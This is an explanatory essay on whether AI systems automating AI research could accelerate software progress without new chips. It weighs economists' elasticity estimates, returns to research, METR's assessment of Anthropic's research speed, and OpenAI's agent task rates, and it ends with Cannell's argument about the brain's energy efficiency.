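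Tom Davidson, now at the research organization Forethought, argues against Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs worldwide are at the true frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a month at 25 percent utilization perform about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but 100,000 times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiment.

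The two positions are closer than they seem, because both imply that labs need mid-sized experiments more than record training runs. With 1 million H100-equivalents, half of them for research, a lab could run 5,000 of these month-long experiments at once. It could also run about 200 100-day tests of 10²⁵ FLOP each at a time. A lab with a few thousand chips could run only one or two such tests at a time, so compute still gives the largest labs an advantage in finding methods that work at scale.

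Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that frontier companies often find improvements that cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Ten of the smallest would together cut it about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), so a lab could match the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2025 without any breakthrough. This assumes that the improvements work together, which researchers have to check with more experiments.

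### If hardware stood still

If nobody could add chips, the gains from applying old methods at a larger scale would eventually stop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how to remove these gains from estimates of algorithmic progress. In his example, with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the better model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold saving. But if it trained a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the saving at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

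Davidson concludes that the correction is small, because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months, and training runs grow only a little in that time. It would be much larger if they measured an old method's gain after training runs had grown for years. With his invented numbers, tripling compute inflates the measured saving by a factor of 1.3. If new methods gained from scale as strongly as the Transformer did against the LSTM, the factor would be 1.4 to 1.6.

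The same correction gives a rough estimate of yearly progress if training runs stayed the same size. At the recent growth rate of frontier compute, scale inflates the yearly saving by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Removing that effect reduces a sixfold yearly saving to about 3.3-fold to 3.7-fold, and a tenfold saving to about 5.5-fold to 6.2-fold. These estimates are probably too low, since few later methods can have gained as much from scale as the Transformer did.

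Training runs could also keep growing for a while on a fixed stock of chips. If a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents has been using 23,000 of them for a 100-day run, it can make the run ten times larger by using 230,000, although it would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. If training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, they would take about 1.6 years to become ten times larger.

The search for new methods would probably slow down sooner. Labs found the recent savings while their research compute was growing several-fold each year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats that growth as one cause of algorithmic progress. If research compute stayed constant, a lab could still run thousands of experiments, but new savings would be harder to find once researchers had used up the easier ideas. To keep up the pace, they would have to choose better experiments or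 learn more from each one.

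## Can AI research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips?

A lab that can't get more chips could still add research labor by using AI systems as researchers. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model can afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Whether this extra labor would accelerate progress depends on how well it can replace experiments and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Nobody has measured either well, and some published estimates imply that progress would accelerate while others imply that it would fade.

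### What extra researchers can do with the same compute

Both sides of the dispute use a formula from economics that combines two inputs into one output:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labor (human or AI) and K is experiment compute, all measured relative to today's levels. α is the weight on labor, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

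Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives labor and compute equal weight (α = 0.5) and keeps compute at today's level (K = 1). With ρ = −0.2, ten times the labor gives

(0.5 × 10^−0.2 + 0.5)^−5 ≈ (0.315 + 0.5)^−5 ≈ 2.8

times the present pace. As labor grows further, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the 0.5 for compute stays. Progress therefore never exceeds 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's pace, however many researchers there are and however fast they think.

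| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^0.5 × K^0.5, which grows without limit as L increases. If ρ is positive, the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and labor can replace compute altogether.

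With ten times the labor, the rows from −0.4 to 0 give similar results, between 2.4 and 3.2, so a lab can't tell from its early experience with AI researchers which row describes it. The results diverge only after labor has grown by several orders of magnitude.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of ideas getting harder to find with a lab that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

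| Doubling | AI researchers | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the fading case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before but has only twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes 1.5 times as long. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so with twice as many researchers it takes three-quarters as long. The doubling times then add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months, when the formula gives infinite efficiency, so something the formula leaves out has to stop the process before then.

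The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r = 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. With r = 0.7, the next four take about 40, 55, 75 and 100 days. A lab would still improve its software about 30-fold in under a year, so r below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

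This example leaves out experiments. If labor has a weight of 0.5 and the elasticity is 1, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort only about 1.4-fold (2^0.5). That halves the effective returns, so r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

With an elasticity below 1, labor also matters less as it becomes more plentiful. At ρ = −0.2, its effective weight falls from 0.5 today to 0.39 after a tenfold increase and 0.2 after a thousandfold increase. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that progress could then keep accelerating on fixed compute only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant team of humans would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

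Progress can also speed up for a while and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the two parts use equal amounts of compute at first, cutting the improvable part's compute to zero only doubles the overall efficiency.

### The case for a bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that machine learning researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it, which takes compute. Since nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, they turned to other industries, where inputs commonly complement each other. For example, a study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7.

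That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits progress to about six times today's pace. Erdil and Barnett concluded that a software explosion would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, who quotes their argument, says that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson replies that researchers can use smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, so the elasticity of substitution between them hardly matters.

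Davidson observes that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past ten years, even as experiments close to the size of the largest models became rarer. This is good evidence that researchers can manage with few such experiments, which a skeptic could argue are the only ones that count. It is weaker evidence that researchers could manage with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew throughout those years and allowed many more small experiments.

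AI researchers could also choose experiments better, look for bugs before starting them, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, and analyze every result in depth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 percent. With an elasticity of 1, that gives compute a weight of only about 0.2. But a lab with hundreds of times more labor would have far less than a tenth of today's compute per researcher, which the interviews didn't cover.

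Davidson's other main objection is that ordinary firms are a poor guide to AI research. In the studies behind the estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two. Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, possibly because firms have time to reorganize around the input they have most of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize its research within weeks.

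The studies also count workers without measuring how clever they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this difference in a model where only humans can do some research tasks. Greater efficiency provides more AI labor for the other tasks, and greater capability reduces the share that only humans can do. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether cleverer researchers would need fewer experiments.

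These replies are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a measured replacement. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, depends largely on his judgment that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than 30-fold. He acknowledges that a skeptic could simply disagree.

### Four labs, two opposite answers

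Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If compute can easily replace researchers, the elasticity should be high, because labs would buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

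The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, the two are close substitutes. If they are weighted equally, a thousand times as much labor would speed up research about 330-fold on the same chips.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at the size of its frontier models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). This elasticity can't be negative, so the true value is probably close to zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

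The two versions give different results because a single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so large that the cost of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. When an input's share of the budget grows as its price falls, buyers are probably using it to replace something else, but when the share grows as the price rises, they probably can't do without it.

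Better software can relieve the shortage in the first version but not in the second. In the second, if software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can do twice as much with its research compute, but its frontier model also uses twice as much effective compute, so the lab can run only as many frontier-size experiments as before.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every lab in every year, which in effect holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill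 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The second version is less plausible today because Anthropic's training runs are small. If Anthropic used half its chips for research, it could run about 20 experiments of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

A fixed stock of chips could also limit which methods are useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the lab has more compute. The Transformer's advantage, which grew with scale, suggests that some real methods behave a little like this. But labs may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more compute every year. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for others.

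### Are the returns high enough?

Estimates of r start by comparing how fast software has improved with how much effort went into it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but all are very uncertain. Paper counts are also a rough measure of effort because researchers borrow ideas from other fields, as with the Transformer, which uses a type of connection inspired by computer vision.

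They also made an estimate from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its rough share of research spending. In natural logarithms:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If compute stops growing, only labor, which makes up a third of the research effort, can increase. Even with an elasticity of 1, this reduces the returns to about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. That result assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, which is at the low end of recent estimates. With tenfold progress, the returns would be about 0.67, still below 1.

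Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by starting with image recognition and making a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains from improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
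| The easier ideas run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed hardware divide r by about 2.4, not much less than Ho and Whitfill's factor of three. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the first two adjustments, which nearly triple r. Researchers who are more capable as well as more numerous should produce more, but how much more is uncertain. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Their full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

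Cunningham and colleagues avoid separate assumptions about labor and experiments by asking how much research productivity rises when models improve by one point on Epoch AI's capability index. The condition for progress to keep accelerating without more inputs is

returns to research × gain in research per point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They set the returns at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Each point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point recently raised it by at most about 9 percent, but expect that figure to rise.

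That threshold depends heavily on the measured rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while inputs tripled, the returns would be 1.6 and the threshold about 9 percent, the same as the upper estimate for today. Research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore can't rule out that labs are already close to the threshold.

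### The time a training run takes

AI researchers can write a better training method in a day, but a new model that uses it may take months to train. A model can help design its successor only after its own training is finished. If each run takes 100 days, there is time for only about three generations a year. To fit three years of progress into one, each generation would have to produce a full year's worth.

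*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this delay keeps capability finite at any given time, however much each step adds. The accelerating example above reaches infinity after eight months only because its steps keep getting shorter. If steps have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period. If each step also multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential.

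A steady exponential can still be very fast. If each generation takes a month and triples effective compute, effective compute grows about 530,000-fold (3¹²) in a year. If each generation takes four months, it grows 27-fold.

Ord expects feedback loops in AI development to take anywhere from seconds, for improving the software around a finished model, to months for pretraining and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. He expects the gains from the fastest loops to run out quickly because those loops cover only a small part of AI development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle determines the pace of progress.

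Labs can shorten training by using some of their efficiency gains for speed, as Eth and Davidson suggest. For example, a 30-fold improvement could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Labs can also use more chips for less time. Anthropic has enough chips to use ten times as many on a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which would cut it from about 100 days to 10, and a run of this size is far below the latency wall.

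Other parts of the cycle are harder to shorten. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some ideas depend on the results of earlier experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model often has to finish a long task before it can learn from the result.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. This changed their probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But that version lets training time shrink without limit, so it doesn't show the effect of a fixed minimum training time.

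### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden simulated a lab that keeps its compute constant but replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the lab would make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten. The chances of making the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40 and 10 percent.

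They assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress and compute the other half. Software alone must therefore advance six times as fast as usual to fit three years of AI progress into one. Automation speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32 at the start of their simulations, with a median of 8. If software kept advancing at eight times its usual pace, it would produce four years of AI progress in one. The 60 percent figure therefore depends more on the initial jump than on later acceleration.

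The size of that jump is partly guesswork. Five AI researchers thought such a workforce would speed up overall progress between 2-fold and 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden also calculated it with their own formula, which counts 30 copies as about 7.7 (30^0.6) because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Multiplying that by the 30-fold thinking speed gives 231 times the labor, and taking the square root gives 15 times the pace of progress.

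The square root assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. With ρ = −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, the same workforce would raise the pace only 7.5-fold. With their median values for everything else, each doubling of software would then take about 7 percent longer than the last, and the slowdown would get steeper. Software would double 13 or 14 times in a year, which by their measure is less than two years of overall progress. With the manufacturing elasticity, even unlimited labor would fall just short of the sixfold pace needed for three years of progress in one.

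Those lower figures assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If it does, the correct figures fall somewhere between them and Davidson and Houlden's results. Davidson, allowing for a compute bottleneck, estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years.

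Davidson and Houlden call constant compute a conservative assumption. A lab that automated its research would probably keep adding chips, which would let it run more experiments and more AI researchers.

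## What have the labs' own research speeds shown so far?

An outside assessment in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. AI seems to have caused most of the speedup. But Anthropic kept adding chips, so the result is only indirect evidence about research with a fixed number of chips.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown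 calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The index rises by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so doubling the index's growth rate means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now grow about a hundredfold.

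The result depends on which models the comparison includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the data included Anthropic's newest internal models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, replots the chart and shows that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a smaller increase in the growth rate, also fits the data well.

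| Analysis | Recent growth rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| One jump, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's early models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their earlier progress look too fast. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly solved, so fewer of them are useful for comparing the newest models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

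METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

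Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the parts most relevant to the question of hardware. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

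There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's own estimate was close to the finding. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the factor just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. These figures draw on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent confirmation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

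### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her inference starts from the two sources of effective compute, training compute and better algorithms. Training compute grew no faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If s is the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms and m is the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up, then

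s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

A share of one half gives m = 3, and a share of two thirds gives m = 2.5. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Cotra accounts for experiments by using the production function with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, in which progress grows with the square root of labor. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labor needed to sustain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra puts the gain in labor at perhaps tenfold after several months at that pace.

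A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some of their work would overlap.

The estimate is sensitive to METR's figure because squaring magnifies any error. If algorithms accounted for 56 percent of earlier growth, a 1.3-fold acceleration requires about 2.4 times the labor, while a threefold acceleration requires about 21 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

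Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. Such reports are probably too high. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, the gain would be about sixfold to eightfold.

Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier report of a fourfold productivity gain. It takes the claim to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

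Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the quality of the code is similar, every model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. He guesses that research and development as a whole doubles in speed when researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. Much of the gap between this figure and Cotra's tenfold could arise because the two estimates are for doubling different things. Doubling algorithmic progress alone takes far less labor than doubling all capability growth while training compute stays on its old trend.

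### Did the chips do part of the work?

A lab with faster researchers has more ideas to test, so it has a reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this response accounts for much of what METR attributes to AI. Karthik Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

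If AI makes researchers K times as productive and compute stays at the same price, the best response is to use K times as much research compute. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. With K = 4, extra labor contributes a factor of 2.1 and extra compute a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, splits METR's 80 percent in these proportions. This attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI, 36 percent to research compute, and the remaining 20 percent to other causes. Some of the staff METR interviewed described the same mechanism. One said that people could now try ten ideas at once, and another said that code no longer held them back but compute still did. METR ruled out faster growth in training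 compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

Tadepalli names three assumptions that could restore METR's figure:

- Extra compute gets expensive quickly, with its cost rising about 2.5-fold for each doubling of the amount a lab uses. If labor and compute complement each other more strongly than in the formula, AI's share would stay below 75 percent even at a fourfold rise.
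- Anthropic moved slowly, and after a year had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions at any lab.
- Labor matters far more than compute, with weights of about 90 to 10. But labs spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a labor weight below 0.55.

The size of Anthropic's fleet supports METR's position here. The old pace of progress already included ordinary growth in compute, so only growth above that trend can explain an acceleration. If labor really rose tenfold, the full adjustment would require ten times as much research compute as the trend would have provided. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and research already took about 60 percent of it in 2025. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers and moved every chip to research,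 its research compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.7.

| Response to a tenfold gain in labor | Research compute relative to trend | Labor's share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment at a constant price | 10-fold | 55% |
| Cost rises 2.5-fold per doubling | 2-fold | about 80% |
| All chips moved to research | 1.7-fold | about 85% |

With a fourfold gain in labor, the figure in the last row would be about 77 percent. Allowing 20 percent for other causes, as Tadepalli does, AI would account for 60 to 70 percent of the whole acceleration. That is less than METR's guess but well above half. AI's share could be lower if Anthropic's research compute surged recently, which a yearly average would not show.

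Data on how the company divides its chips would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose their compute allocation, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own position on all three, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment. Even a verified split between the two wouldn't answer Tadepalli, because his argument depends on how much compute goes to experiments and how fast that amount has grown.

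If much of the labs' progress came from extra research compute, a legal cap on that compute would slow progress more than METR's account suggests.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI measures more directly how much help its researchers get. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

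These rates alone wouldn't produce a tenfold gain. If agents took over 46 percent of a researcher's work, the rest took as long as before, and checking the results took no time, the researcher would get through about 1.9 times as much (1 ÷ 0.54). For a tenfold gain, agents would have to take over 90 percent. The calculation leaves out the time that agents save on tasks they can't finish alone and the possibility that researchers now take on projects they would once have skipped. It also compares two different companies. Still, it is a reason to prefer the lower estimates of the gain in labor, at least for OpenAI.

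OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as its measures of research activity. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

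AI labor also uses chips that could run experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If an H100 rents for about $3 an hour, $2,400 would rent 33 of them for a full day. Two thousand such researchers would use 67,000 H100s. Half of OpenAI's compute went to research at the end of 2025, and 67,000 H100s would be about 8 percent of that half. The true share is probably lower, because list prices include a profit margin. At this level of use, AI labor takes little compute from experiments, but a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't increase it tenfold without giving up most of its experiments, unless its models needed less compute to run.

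### What would have happened without new chips?

No lab has stopped adding chips, so nobody has observed AI-driven research on fixed hardware. But the acceleration at Anthropic weighs against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that labor sped up while compute grew at its usual rate. If experiments had been a tight bottleneck, the extra labor would have made little difference.

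If capability growth doubled, algorithmic progress must have sped up about 2.8-fold. That rules out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which would cap the speedup at twofold. The manufacturing figure of about 0.7 roughly fits, because it gives a 2.4-fold speedup for ten times the labor and its cap is well above 2.8-fold. If the true acceleration was only 1.3-fold, even 0.5 remains possible.

Davidson therefore thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument. The evidence has moved him strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterward. He also notes that some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, a constraint that a lab with growing compute would never notice. METR's finding of no foreseeable bottleneck is some evidence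 against a later one, but it covers only the next year at a company that expects to keep buying chips.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of what a freeze would cost. Suppose Anthropic's research compute would have quadrupled over a year but stayed constant instead. By the end of the year, software progress would be slower by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. A 2.8-fold speedup would shrink to about 1.5-fold. With training compute also frozen, algorithms would have to supply all the growth in capability:

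0.56 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84

Anthropic's models would then be improving at about 84 percent of their pace before the acceleration. On these assumptions, AI labor in late 2026 would almost make up for a year without new chips, but would not speed progress up. A second such year would cut the pace by another factor of 1.9 unless AI labor kept growing. The estimate would be too low if better software made experiments much cheaper, and too high if labor and compute complement each other more strongly than the formula allows.

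*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments, and a lab could test this question directly. It could freeze one team's research compute for six months while a similar team's doubled, and give both the same AI help. By Greenblatt's formula, the frozen team would be about 27 percent slower than the other. With the manufacturing elasticity and ten times the labor, it would be about 38 percent slower. The lab would need many teams to tell those two results apart, because research output varies a lot between projects.

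## Do physical ceilings rule out a fast takeoff?

The known physical ceilings don't rule out a fast takeoff, because they apply to hardware and a fast takeoff could come from software. Conventional chips can probably become about two orders of magnitude more energy efficient. Guesses about how much software can still improve range from one order of magnitude to 17, and nobody has derived any of them from physics.

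### The case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on graphics processors and machine learning, made the best-known version of the argument from ceilings in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If practical computers could eventually do the brain's work with a millionth of its energy, hardware could still become a million times more efficient after AI matched people. That is perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, which a capable AI might achieve much faster. But if the brain is near the practical limit, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement just to match it, leaving little for a sudden jump.

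The human brain uses roughly 20 watts. Cannell works with 10 watts, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) he estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10 W ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

That is about 620,000 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 20 watts, it would be twice as much.

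Cannell compares this with the minimum energy a device of the same kind could use. He thinks a synapse works like an analog multiplier with a precision of about 8 bits. Such a device represents a number by an amount of charge and needs around 100,000 charge carriers to keep noise from obscuring the result. At 0.1 eV per carrier, one operation takes about 10,000 eV, which works out to 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

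The wiring adds about another watt. Cannell treats a nerve fiber as a row of tiles one nanometer long, each using up to 1 eV to pass on a bit, and applies this to roughly a million kilometers of fiber carrying 10 bits a second. By this count, the brain is within about a factor of ten of its limit.

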